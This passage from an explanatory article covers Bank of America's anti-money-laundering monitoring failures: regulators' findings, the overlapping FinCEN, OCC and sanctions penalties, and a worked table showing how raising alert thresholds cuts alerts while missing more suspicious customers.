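Some of the bank's other systems made earlier decisions permanent. Crowley and Priamursky describe software that released a payment automatically if its alert matched one that an analyst had previously cleared. If the analyst had been wrong, nobody would review the later payments and discover the mistake. The system also gave zero points for signs of structuring (splitting up cash transactions to avoid reporting rules) by certain customers whom the bank classed as exempt. A bank can limit both risks by giving each automatic clearance an expiry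 date and sending a random sample of the cleared payments to someone who hasn't seen the earlier decision.

In a December 2024 order, the OCC listed transaction monitoring and models among the bank's unsafe or unsound practices. Vixio's *Latest Payments News* quotes the OCC's criticism of a "systemic failure" to set appropriate thresholds for opening cases. In 2026 the OCC found that 18% to 44% of the suspicious activity the system captured from 2019 to 2023 never reached an investigator, according to Crowley and Priamursky of Lowenstein Sandler. The law firm's *AML Regulatory Roundup* (2026) applies those percentages to suspicious activity for which the bank filed no SAR. The two descriptions differ because an investigation can end without a report.

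Even alerts that passed the threshold could wait a long time. In 2024, about 200,000 had no investigator assigned. A bank that calculates its share of false alerts from completed reviews leaves out such alerts, so the figure will be misleading if investigators take the easy ones first.

### How the penalties overlap

The bank owes FinCEN and the OCC $1.2 billion in total. FinCEN's penalty was $1.2 billion and the OCC's was $750 million, but FinCEN credited the OCC's penalty against its own, which leaves $450 million owed to FinCEN. The bank also agreed to pay the Treasury's sanctions office $11.6 million over 475 apparent violations. Crowley and Priamursky count this sum as part of the $1.2 billion, but KSAT and NDTV Profit's *Bank of America Hit With $1.2 Billion Penalty* treat it as separate, which makes the total slightly more than $1.21 billion. Merrill's $7.5 million penalty is from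 the SEC's earlier case.

The bank must also work with a third party to look for suspicious activity it may have missed in past transactions, and must accept independent reviews of its monitoring.

### When fewer alerts mean more misses

Raising the alert threshold can reduce alerts as much as improving the model can, so Bank of America's "case load reduction" would not by itself have shown that the model was better. The bank in the earlier example might flag 9,000 customers, of whom 900 are suspicious, and miss another 2,000 suspicious customers.

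| | Customers flagged | Suspicious customers found | False alert share | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current system | 9,000 | 900 | 90% | 31% |
| Same scores, higher threshold | 4,500 | 630 | 86% | 22% |
| Better model | 4,500 | 900 | 80% | 31% |
| Same scores, lower threshold | 19,000 | 1,900 | 90% | 66% |

The higher threshold halves the number of alerts and reduces the share that are false, but the bank misses 270 more suspicious customers. Managers might notice that the bank files fewer suspicious activity reports, but they could attribute the drop to less crime. The bank would detect the loss if it took a new sample of customers below the threshold, focusing on those who used to be above it.

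The same caution applies to models that sort alerts raised by older rules. The graph-based model kept over 90% of the true positives the rules had found, but that figure leaves out any suspicious customers the rules missed. If the rules had found 900 of 2,900 suspicious customers, keeping 90% of those 900 would mean finding 810, or 28% of the total.

In the last row of the table, lowering the threshold finds 1,000 more suspicious customers but also flags 9,000 more innocent ones. Bank of America would probably have flagged fewer innocent customers for each suspicious one, because yields just below its threshold were high. If 40% of 16,000 extra investigations a month led to SARs, investigators would clear the customers in the other 9,600. Most of those customers would never know they had been investigated, as long as the bank had enough investigators to clear them before it restricted their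 accounts.
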